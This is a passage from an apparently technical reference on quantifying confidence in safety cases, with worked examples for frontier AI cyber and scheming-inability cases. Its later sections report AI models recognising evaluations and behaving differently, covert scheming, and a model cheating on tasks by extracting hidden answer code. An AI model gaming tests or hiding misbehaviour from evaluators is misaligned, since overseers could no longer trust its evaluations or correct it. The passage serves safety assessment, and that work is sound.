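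The unreachable-code example is stable in the same sense. Under the rule that gives no credit without the side-claim, the side-claim has a slope of 0.995, and the others have slopes below 0.1. An error in any one of the three confidences cannot move the side-claim out of first place, because the ranking depends on the positions of the nodes in the argument, which the confidence figures do not affect. The side-claim loses first place if the rule treats its failure differently, so a ranking that withstands an error in any one input can still depend on the choice of rule.

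Rankings are much less stable among nodes in similar positions. Suppose a claim needs two premises that should have confidences of 0.95 and 0.97, and the experts' estimates scatter around those values with a standard deviation of 0.02. The estimates put the premises in the wrong order about 24% of the time. With twenty premises, one at 0.95 and nineteen at 0.97, the weakest gets the lowest estimate only about 23% of the time. That is better than the 5% expected from a random choice, but a poor basis for committing a month's work. If the weakest premise should have a confidence of only 0.80, the same experts would identify it almost every time.

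This is a problem for Bloomfield and Rushby's order of work, in which reviewers remove clearly weak subclaims before anyone calculates confidence. Everybody has accepted the remaining subclaims as true, so their confidences will tend to be close together near the top of the scale. When confidences are that close, small errors change the ranking. The soundness check makes the total confidence more believable, but it leaves fewer weak subclaims to find by ranking.

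If experts misjudge every doubt by the same factor, the ranking of premises in a pure conjunction stays the same, but the ranking in an argument that also includes alternative premises can change. Suppose a claim needs premise A and at least one of two independent premises, B and C. The experts put doubt at 2% for A and 10% each for B and C. A then contributes 2% of doubt and the pair contributes 1%, so A looks more important. If every doubt should have been three times as large, A contributes 6% and the pair 9%, so the pair is more important.

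Selective overconfidence is the most dangerous error, because experts may be most confident about what they have misunderstood. The Birnbaum measure helps here because, for a node without parents, it does not depend on the analyst's confidence in that node. If the experts had rated the specification in the testing network at 99.9% instead of 99%, its Birnbaum measure after a passed test would still be 0.369, but its share of the remaining doubt would fall from 73% to 21%. An analyst who suspects overconfidence should look first at how far confidence in the top claim would fall if each node were false, and then at how likely each node is to be false.

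### What a model cannot rank

A sensitivity analysis can vary only what is in the model. In the X-ray example, the statement that the developers have identified all causes of excess radiation appears as context, which the calculation does not include. Graydon and Holloway object that a missed cause would obviously affect safety. The statement would also have no score in a sensitivity ranking.

Details inside a node can be lost in the same way. The manual of the SERENE project, which offers patterns for building Bayesian networks of safety arguments, has one node for how often failures occur and another for how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four failure rates and the same four severities. The most frequent failure is the mildest in one system and the most severe in the other, which makes the second system's expected harm about a million times greater.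 The two networks are identical because the way rates and severities pair up isn't an input, so varying both nodes wouldn't reveal the difference.

Questionnaires have similar gaps. Nair and colleagues assess the trustworthiness of a hazard log, the project's list of known hazards, partly by asking whether information exists on the competence of the people who compiled it. Graydon and Holloway imagine a log compiled by two engineers with a long and well-documented record of incompetence. Every answer is still favourable, so the method can produce very high confidence in the log.

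An analyst can add a node for completeness, as Bloomfield and Rushby do with side-claims, or mark a general worry as a residual concern. Such a node may well rank first, and the team would then know to re-examine the hazard list, but not which hazard is missing. Evidence about the listed hazards cannot show how much confidence the node deserves, because even a perfect proof that hazard A is gone gives no information about a hazard that nobody has thought of. People have to find the missing hazard by searching for defeaters, asking a different team to repeat the hazard analysis, or studying accidents in similar systems.

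### The effort, and what practitioners think of it

Most of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed disliked quantitative methods, and hardly any had used one on a real system. Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite these interviews, report that participants doubted whether a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number" and whether the results are trustworthy. Diemert and Weber identify the extra work as another main barrier. Because the participants had little experience with the methods, their opinions are better evidence of why few teams use them than of whether they work.

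Diemert and Weber estimate the work by counting decisions. They model an argument as a regular tree and base its size on six published cases, which have between 261 and 503 nodes. They compare the Bayesian method of Hobbs and Lloyd, the Dempster-Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, and their own method, Certus.

In Certus, the team describes belief with nine verbal levels, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each level is a fuzzy set, meaning a range of belief without sharp boundaries. The team assigns a level to each item of evidence and writes a short expression for each claim above it. The expression can take the lowest level among the supporting claims, take roughly their average, or list a result for each combination of levels. A claim with two supports has 81 combinations, so listing them all is laborious, but standard expressions cover most steps.

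The figures below are for an argument with about 350 nodes. The columns with defaults are for a team that configures one step in five by hand and keeps the tool's default settings for the rest.

| Method | Decisions, everything by hand | Decisions, with defaults | Hours, with defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

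Diemert and Weber's figure of 270 hours for Certus with everything done by hand looks wrong, because their formula and stated times give about 94. The times per decision are only assumptions, but if the estimates are anywhere near correct, effort alone is a weak reason to reject the methods. Two working days for a Bayesian network, or three to four for Dempster-Shafer theory, is little compared with the time it takes to produce the evidence for a safety-critical system.

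A more worrying problem is that Diemert and Weber allow five minutes for each judgement about evidence but only 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. About 11 of the 14 hours for the Bayesian network are therefore spent on evidence, even though the choice between "all needed" and "any one is enough" can change confidence more than any item of evidence. If each decision about how claims combine also took five minutes, the totals would rise to about 40 hours for the Bayesian network, 61 for Dempster-Shafer theory and 33 for Certus.

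Defaults save time but make the ranking less reliable. The default assumed for the Bayesian method gives all the children of a claim equal weight, so each child's influence depends on how many siblings it has. In Certus, if an expression takes the lowest level among a claim's supports, improving any support except the weakest has no effect. If a team accepts the defaults for four steps in five, its list of critical nodes will probably reflect those defaults. None of the estimates includes the time needed to elicit a plausible range for each input, which a useful tornado diagram requires.

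### Whether anyone has checked the flagged nodes

Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical assessments among the twelve methods, and neither tested whether the nodes a method flags are the weak ones. Cyra and Górski's experiment compared calculated conclusions with students' conclusions. Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that people in such surveys often give the answer they think the researchers want, and that the experts had no data on accuracy to base their judgments on.

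The later studies of assurance arguments discussed above do not fill this gap. Hobbs and colleagues' warning about one reviewer's approvals came from an invented project, so it could not have revealed a real fault. Diemert and Weber measure the work a method requires, not its accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for confidence figures: whether different people get similar results when they apply a method to the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems given low confidence have more accidents. They add that repeatability is not enough, since a method that always reported "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. Accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential, so the last test would take years.

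Rankings may be easier to test than totals, because researchers can set the correct answer in advance. They could introduce a known fault, such as a miscalibrated instrument, into a finished safety case and ask several teams who are unaware of it to elicit the numbers and rank the nodes. They could then count how often the faulty node appears in the top five. Comparing this count with those from a list sorted by the experts' own confidence and from reviewers working without any model would show how much the sensitivity analysis had added.

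## A quantified frontier AI example: part of a cyber misuse safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, quantified confidence in part of an argument that a frontier AI model would not create unacceptable cyber risk. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's method as it stood at the time, with its product and sum-of-doubts rules. They wanted to know whether a developer could calculate confidence in such a claim, and whether the calculation would help the developer decide which doubts to investigate first. They invented the confidence figures for illustration, so the results are about the method rather than any particular model.

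### The template behind the example

Barrett and colleagues expanded an inability argument from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The argument's main claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support this. The first is that the system would not make attackers more capable of conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any already known.

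For conventional attacks, the developer starts from the easiest ways the system could cause harm, such as helping a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then tests the system on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver hacks a target computer to find a hidden string of text. The claim holds if the system does not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. Two of the side-claims are that the exercises are a fair substitute for real attacks and that the testers brought out the system's full abilities.

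Nobody can write such a test for an unforeseen kind of attack. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues therefore rely on monitoring after deployment, a protocol for revising the safety case when monitoring detects something new, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. They list two defeaters: harm may occur faster than the developer can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

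The template contains no confidence figures. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold, "unacceptable risk", because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. They acknowledged that this treats every claim as either true or false. They suggested that later work could assign probabilities to the claims and establish which defeaters matter most, and Barrett and colleagues attempted both.

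Even with numbers, the template would cover only part of a safety case. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls it a proof of concept and says a full case would also need arguments on topics such as the organisation's safety culture and staff training.

### Seven days to take the system offline

Barrett and colleagues expanded the branch on novel attacks. One new claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. Another is that such an attack would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, because no past novel attack had caused more than that in the seven days after its detection. The two periods do not quite match, because the developer's seven days also include the time before detection.

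They quantified only the claim about the seven days. It rests on three subclaims and a side-claim that the three steps follow one another without delay. Each subclaim has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. The table lists the seven hypothetical inputs. Its last two columns are this reference's own calculations, using the product rule.

| Input | Confidence | Slope | Gain if certain |
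|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.116 |
| Side-claim about the monitoring evidence | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Side-claim about the revision evidence | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
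| Side-claim that the test of the emergency protocol was realistic | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.044 |

The template is an inability argument, but this part of the case is closer to a control argument. It is about the developer's ability to notice an attack and respond in time, and none of its inputs concerns what the model can do.

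The product rule gives

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.174,

which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of zero.

That zero is a lower limit and does not mean the claim is false. Barrett and colleagues say the limit assumes the claims are independent, but it holds however they are related. On these inputs, confidence in the seven-day claim lies between 0 and 0.6 (the lowest input) whatever the dependence, and it is 0.17 if the claims are independent. Even 0.6 would be a weak basis for deployment.

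Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. If all seven parts have the same confidence c, the two rules give

product: c^7 = 0.95, so c = 0.9927

sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − c) = 0.95, so c = 0.9929.

Each part needs about 99.3% confidence, and the two rules nearly agree because the doubts are now small. The 99.3% figure follows from arithmetic alone, so it applies to any argument with seven independent, necessary parts, whether the argument concerns an AI model or a set of brakes. An argument with a hundred such parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

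Barrett and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the evidence could support such figures for this claim. Confidence in the shutdown depends partly on predicting whether executives would take a product offline despite the cost. Confidence in the monitoring must account for attackers who try to avoid detection. Barrett and colleagues cite the computer worm Stuxnet and the spyware Pegasus as cases in which attackers exploited weaknesses for long periods without anyone noticing.

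They suggest two ways to reach higher confidence but tried neither. A developer could support a claim with several different lines of argument instead of a single chain, or could make a weaker top claim that itself contains a probability, for example that the chance of cyber harm above a stated sum is no more than some percentage.

### What a sensitivity analysis of these numbers finds

Following Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues conclude that such figures are better for comparisons than as absolute measures of confidence. The slopes in the table add little even as comparisons because, as in any pure conjunction, they only rank the inputs from lowest to highest. The monitoring evidence is the critical node because its assigned value of 0.6 is the lowest, and the two inputs at 0.9 rank last.

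The sum-of-doubts rule does not rank the inputs. The doubts total 1.5 and the largest is 0.4, so changing any one input, even removing all its doubt, leaves the result at zero. A tornado diagram would have seven bars of length zero. Removing all the doubt from two inputs together raises the result above zero for only four pairs, all of which include the monitoring evidence.

A different argument structure would make the ranking more informative. Barrett and colleagues mention that monitoring could combine automated analysis of dark-web chat groups with threat reports shared by companies' security teams. Suppose that either source was enough for timely detection, that each alone justified 0.6 confidence in it, and that the two failed independently. Confidence in detection would rise to 0.84 and confidence in the seven-day claim to 0.24.

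The slope for each monitoring source would then be 0.12, the lowest of all, although 0.6 would still be the lowest confidence figure. The side-claim about the realism of the emergency test would have the highest slope, 0.35. This order cannot be determined by looking at the inputs alone. It depends on the two sources being independent, which is doubtful because an attacker who avoids discussing an attack online may also be good at avoiding corporate security teams.

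### Bloomfield and Rushby's later reading

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in December 2025, after they had stopped recommending either of the older rules for general use. They treat the three subclaims as a chain in which each step depends on the success of the earlier ones:

confidence = P(detection) × P(revision | detection) × P(removal | detection and revision).

This is the chain rule of probability, which requires no assumption of independence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the subclaims are already worded in this conditional form. For example, the revision protocol has a deadline of five days after detection, so any figure for it is conditional on the attack having been detected. On this reading the product rule is exact, although it earlier looked like an approximation. They report the product for the three subclaims, 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, as 21.772%. This is higher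 than 0.17 because it leaves out the side-claim about delay. Multiplying by that side-claim's 0.8 gives 0.174 again.

Reading the calculation as a chain also answers an objection that Barrett and colleagues raised against it themselves. They noted that one budget and one team might serve all three functions, and that the decision to shut down would depend on what the monitoring found. In a chain, the estimates should account for these dependencies. If good funding helps both detection and shutdown, prompt detection is a sign of good funding, so confidence in a prompt shutdown should be higher given that detection went well. The product is exact only if the estimators state their confidence in each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Nobody has yet had to make such estimates, because the inputs are hypothetical.

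The calculation gives the probability that all three steps meet their own deadlines, but the parent claim requires only that the total time stay within seven days. If detection took two days, revision three and shutdown one, the developer would miss the first deadline and still finish within the week. The product is therefore a lower bound on confidence in the seven-day claim. Barrett and colleagues noticed that a quick revision would leave more time for the shutdown, but their formula does not account for this.

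An analyst could avoid the problem by estimating a probability distribution for how long each step takes, then calculating the chance that the total time is seven days or less. A sensitivity analysis of that model would show which step is most likely to use up the seven days. The developer could also run drills to measure some of the inputs.

The chain reading changes the justification for the product but not the ranking, since the formula is still a product. Bloomfield and Rushby keep both older rules as special-purpose supplements, because a very low total can indicate that an argument needs further investigation.

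### Choosing which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to order the work on defeaters. The team has to resolve every defeater in any case, so the order affects only how quickly it makes progress. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, since such changes could make earlier work useless. The team ranks the rest by a score:

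score = (wP × probability + wI × impact) / (wE × effort).

Probability is the chance that investigation will confirm the defeater, and impact is how much confidence in the top claim will rise if investigation refutes the defeater. Effort is the team's own rating of the work involved, from 0 to 1. The team also chooses the three weights, w.

The example compares two defeaters. The first is that attackers working without AI have launched novel attacks that stayed undetected for many weeks, which casts doubt on the monitoring. The second is that people under pressure to keep a system online have failed to follow shutdown protocols. All three weights are 1, and the inputs are again hypothetical.

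| | Monitoring defeater | Shutdown defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The impacts come from the seven-day calculation. Refuting the monitoring defeater raises the first input from 0.6 to 0.85, and the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the shutdown defeater raises the shutdown figure from 0.8 to 0.9, and the total to 0.20. Without rounding, the gains are 0.073 and 0.022. The second case contains an error, because the defeater challenges the side-claim that the test was realistic, but the calculation raises the confidence based on the evidence. Adding 0.1 to the confidence in the side-claim instead would give a gain of 0.025, so the error makes little difference here.

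Impact is the only part of the score that comes from the confidence model, and at equal weights it has little effect. Leaving it out changes the scores only to 1.25 and 0.81. The shutdown defeater would need an impact of 0.46 to equal the other score, but removing all doubt about both the shutdown evidence and its side-claim would add only 0.14 to the total. Barrett and colleagues note that the impacts are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and advise the team to do a sensitivity analysis before setting the weights.

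Such an analysis would show no change in the order in this example, because the monitoring defeater is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort, so it comes first under any positive weights. The effort weight cannot change the order in any example, because it divides every score by the same number. Barrett and colleagues introduced the weights partly so that a team with few resources could take more account of effort, but the formula does not allow this. It would if effort were raised to a power.

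Adding probability to impact is also a mistake when a defeater is likely but unimportant. With equal effort and equal weights, a defeater with a probability of 0.9 and no effect on the top claim would outrank one with a probability of 0.3 and an impact of 0.5. It would make more sense to multiply each possible change in confidence by its probability:

score = (probability × loss if confirmed + (1 − probability) × gain if refuted) / effort.

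If a confirmed defeater removes all support for the seven-day claim, the loss is 0.174 for either defeater, and the scores are 0.25 for the monitoring defeater and 0.15 for the shutdown defeater. The order is unchanged, but a defeater that could not affect the top claim would now score zero.

The gain from refuting a defeater is uncertain, because Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refutation should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. They say they calculated their starting total of 0.17 without considering defeaters. If refutation only restores that total, both impacts are zero.

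### Language models as a panel of estimators

The method needs probabilities for claims and defeaters, often when there is little or no data about them. Organisations sometimes estimate these with the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, as the panel.

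They gave the instances 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and set the model to produce varied answers. Each instance estimated the probability of an event. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to instances whose answers changed less between rounds. An instance that failed to revise its estimate when it had good reason to would therefore also gain weight.

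Barrett and colleagues validated the panel using 100 yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended that October, so it could not have learned the answers in training. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters. When forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Barrett and colleagues think the comparison put the panel at a disadvantage, because the Metaculus figures date from just before each question closed and could draw on months of later news.

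This is encouraging but limited evidence. Calibration does not measure how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from those that don't. If 40% of a set of questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which ones will. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than those on Metaculus, which helped its calibration. The sample was also small, with a hundred questions providing only about ten for each tenth of the probability scale. The instances tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, which would be a useful warning sign, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

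The panel then estimated the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters would prove justified. The figures below are averages over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Threat actors have better data than the evaluators | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber harm outpaces monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
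| Developers have incentives against shutdown | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators under pressure choose favourable tasks | 66% ± 4 |
| Evaluators cannot see all the ways others enhance models | 62% ± 7 |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

Barrett and colleagues take the small standard deviations as a sign that the method is consistent and reproducible. Repeatability is useful, especially to outside reviewers, but as Graydon and Holloway warn, a repeatable method can still be uninformative. Seven of the eight estimates lie within 11 points of each other, so the panel separates the scheming defeater from the rest but does little to rank the other seven. The instances also share the same training data, whatever roles they play. If that data is misleading about cyberattacks, all 50 will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the small standard deviations will not reveal the error.

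The validation questions had known answers and often concerned politics or organisations. No comparable record exists for the defeaters, so good calibration on the validation questions may not carry over to them.

The seven-day calculation did not include these estimates, which would have lowered its result. If a justified monitoring defeater removed all support for timely detection, a 71% chance that the defeater is justified would leave at most 29% confidence in that subclaim, about half the 0.6 in the example. The total would fall from 0.17 to 0.08. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on a real case to remove or weaken most of the defeaters. They expect developers, for now, to use human experts for such estimates, alone or with help from language models.

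## What a sensitivity analysis of a frontier AI safety case would need

Several lines of argument for one claim might justify more confidence than the single chain in the cyber example. But different arguments about an AI model often rely on the same kind of test, so a useful analysis has to include the possibility that that kind of test is misleading.

### Two legs and one shared condition

Suppose a developer claims that a model will not cause some severe harm after release. One leg of the case is inability, based on the model failing tests of the skills that the harm requires. The other is that the safeguards work, based on testers trying and failing to get harmful help from the model. Either leg alone is enough to support the claim. But the test results are evidence about deployment only if the model behaves in the tests much as it will in use. Both legs depend on this condition, which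 is labelled "representativeness" in the network below. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Statement | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tests representative | none | 0.9 |
| Inability leg holds | tests representative / not | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Safeguards leg holds | tests representative / not | 0.9 / 0.4 |

The argument fails only if both legs fail. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the tests are representative, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 if they are not. Therefore

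confidence = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961.

An analyst working from an argument tree would have no node for representativeness and would probably treat the legs as independent. Combining their overall probabilities of 0.86 and 0.85 would then give 1 − 0.14 × 0.15 = 0.979. This understates the doubt by almost half, and the error in the ranking is worse.

| Input | Slope with the shared node | Slope in the tree |
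|---|---|---|
| Tests representative | 0.29 | not in the model |
| Inability leg, tests representative | 0.09 | 0.15 (leg as a whole) |
| Safeguards leg, tests representative | 0.09 | 0.14 (leg as a whole) |
| Inability leg, tests not representative | 0.06 | not in the model |
| Safeguards leg, tests not representative | 0.05 | not in the model |

The tree ranks the two legs about equal and does not identify representativeness as the critical node, although 77% of the doubt comes from the 10% chance that the tests are unrepresentative. A team that trusted the tree would run more tests of the same kind. Even if those tests raised both legs from 0.9 to 0.99 when the tests are representative, confidence would reach only 0.970. Raising the probability of representativeness from 0.90 to 0.95 would bring confidence to 0.9755.

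The tree also handles evidence against the safety case poorly. Suppose somebody shows after release that the model had the dangerous skill all along. Confidence in the safeguards stays at 0.85 in the tree but falls from 0.85 to 0.72 in the network, because tests that missed a skill may also have missed a gap in the safeguards.

At least one published safety case has a similar structure. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In that safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that such harm requires both expert stealth and awareness of the model's own situation, so showing that the model lacks either one is enough. It uses behavioural tests to argue that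 the model lacks both.

### Five requirements

The invented network suggests what a real analysis would have to include.

1. Shared conditions drawn as nodes. Without the representativeness node, no amount of work on the other inputs would have revealed the problem.
2. Probabilities for how the tests behave when a shared condition fails. If both legs were worthless without representative tests, confidence would be 0.891 and the slope for representativeness 0.99. If both legs still held with probability 0.8, the figures would be 0.987 and 0.03. The importance of the critical node therefore depends on two numbers that a developer's ordinary test results do not contain.
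3. Ranges in place of points, varied together. If representativeness could be as low as 0.6, confidence could fall to 0.87. If both legs could be as low as 0.1 without representative tests, it could fall to 0.91. If all three are low together, it falls to 0.67.
4. Several model structures, because the ranking can change with the structure while the estimates stay the same.
5. Recalculation for each new model, including a fresh look at the shared conditions as well as new test scores.

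The fourth requirement is easy to underestimate. The table gives the results for four structures. The legs have the same slopes as in the representative case, except where the safeguards evidence does not depend on representativeness.

| Structure | Confidence | Slope, representativeness | Slope, inability | Slope, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either leg suffices, both depend on representativeness | 0.961 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
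| Either leg suffices, only the inability leg depends on it | 0.979 | 0.06 | 0.135 | 0.14 |
| Both legs are needed | 0.749 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Either leg suffices, provided a side-claim at 0.9 holds | 0.865 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The second row might apply if the evidence for the safeguards came from records of real use. Representativeness then drops from first place to last. In the third row it ranks below both legs, though confidence would still fall to 0.20 if the tests proved unrepresentative.

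In the fourth row, the side-claim that either leg is enough has a slope of 0.96 and ranks above everything else. DeepMind's case needs a side-claim of this kind. Its external reviewers found counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. One was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone needing to hide anything. If a model could cause severe harm without stealth, evidence that it lacks stealth does not establish the top claim, however good the tests are.

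### Evidence that tests are representative

Tests can be unrepresentative because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match the mix and length of runs in real deployment. It turned the failures into new tests and reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is the company's own account, but comparing test results with what happened in use is the right kind of check.

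A second threat is that models recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from several laboratories. Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Models less often say that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation.

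Models also seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published experiments that manipulated how much a model reasoned about being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and fell when they introduced it. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may come from better recognition of tests.

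In the invented network, such training could raise one leg's value while lowering representativeness. If the leg rose from 0.90 to 0.95 in the representative case and representativeness fell from 0.9 to 0.8, confidence would drop from 0.961 to 0.936 despite better test results.

None of these percentages can go straight into the network. The 26% is a share of test problems, whereas the node concerns whether a conclusion carries over to deployment, and a model may recognise a test without behaving differently. The more useful quantity is the one that Vishwarupe and colleagues call the evaluation differential:

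evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts − rate in deployment-like contexts.

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25% and the claim is false, although the test rate, at half the claimed limit, seemed to support it.

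They also prove that a single average over both kinds of context cannot reveal the differential. A model that always shows a behaviour in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones has the same average as a model that shows it half the time in both. Running a benchmark more often therefore adds no evidence for the representativeness node. Evaluators have to give the model the same tasks in both kinds of context and compare the results, which they cannot do for some tasks because nothing like them occurs outside testing.

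This threat weakens inability arguments more than it weakens evidence of danger. A model that does something dangerous in a test has shown that it can, at least under those conditions, whereas a model that fails may lack the skill or may have held back.

Newer models appear to be better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest. An analyst who copied the representativeness figure from last year's safety case would therefore probably overstate representativeness.

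The measurement has its own problems. Whichever model was judging, it rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than other models' transcripts. Which model wrote the deployment transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance and could change the ranking of the judges. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model could also miss up to 0.08 of another's score. Li and colleagues correct for both effects, but they measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted and acts on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

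The reviewers of DeepMind's case judged its tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts for situational awareness. They published no point estimates, partly because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped, and partly because the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. Those disputes lie roughly where the invented network has its critical node.

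A developer could estimate representativeness by counting how many of its earlier models failed in use in ways that the tests had missed. The sample would be small. If one of ten models had failed this way, the 95% interval for the rate of such failures would run from 0.3% to 44.5%. Representativeness would then lie between about 0.56 and 0.997, and confidence in the top claim between 0.86 and 0.99. These ranges also assume that the next model resembles the last ten.

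### Evidence for the legs

The inability leg needs a measurement of what the model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts.

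| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Suppose an inability claim required a horizon below 40 hours. Taken at face value, the first row would support the claim with about 97.5% confidence, and the third would refute it. An analyst who entered 11.3 hours with its published interval would still omit the largest uncertainty, which is the choice of scoring rule, because the interval is calculated under a single rule.

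METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A network of that reasoning would probably give the time horizon a small slope and the benchmark scores a large one. This likely dependence on scores supplied by the developer is reason enough to do a sensitivity analysis.

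METR also found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring. Because OpenAI had detected and reported it, METR thought OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection. In Littlewood and Wright's network, favourable evidence could similarly lower confidence. A model of an AI safety case can represent this effect only if it has a node for whether monitoring works, with an arrow to the record of incidents.

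Evidence from people using AI models goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues' randomised biology trial, published in February 2026, used models from mid-2025 and gave a wide interval for its result. A randomised trial is far better evidence than an expert's guess, but an analyst assessing a model from late 2026 would have to widen the interval again and could not tell from the trial by how much.

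Evaluators sometimes carry a conclusion over from one model to the next. METR had found that small further improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged the model to be such an improvement, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or the actions open to it. This is a reasonable way to save work, but everything inherited from the earlier assessment then depends on the claim that nothing important has changed. That claim is another shared condition and needs its own node. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than four times as long, so the claim can soon stop being true.

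DeepMind's reviewers add that developers are trying to build some of the abilities that a model must lack for the safety case to hold, such as situational awareness, because they make a product more useful. The reviewers want each case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. New operating conditions can also invalidate a case, even when the system hasn't changed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that encounters its first horizontal traffic light in Québec. The structure of the argument stays the same, but the car's earlier driving record is weaker evidence than it seemed.

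### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory when evidence is thin

The evidence above gives no grounds for choosing 0.9 over 0.7 for representativeness. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the analyst leave the difference uncommitted. The inputs below are again invented.

| Input | Belief | Plausibility |
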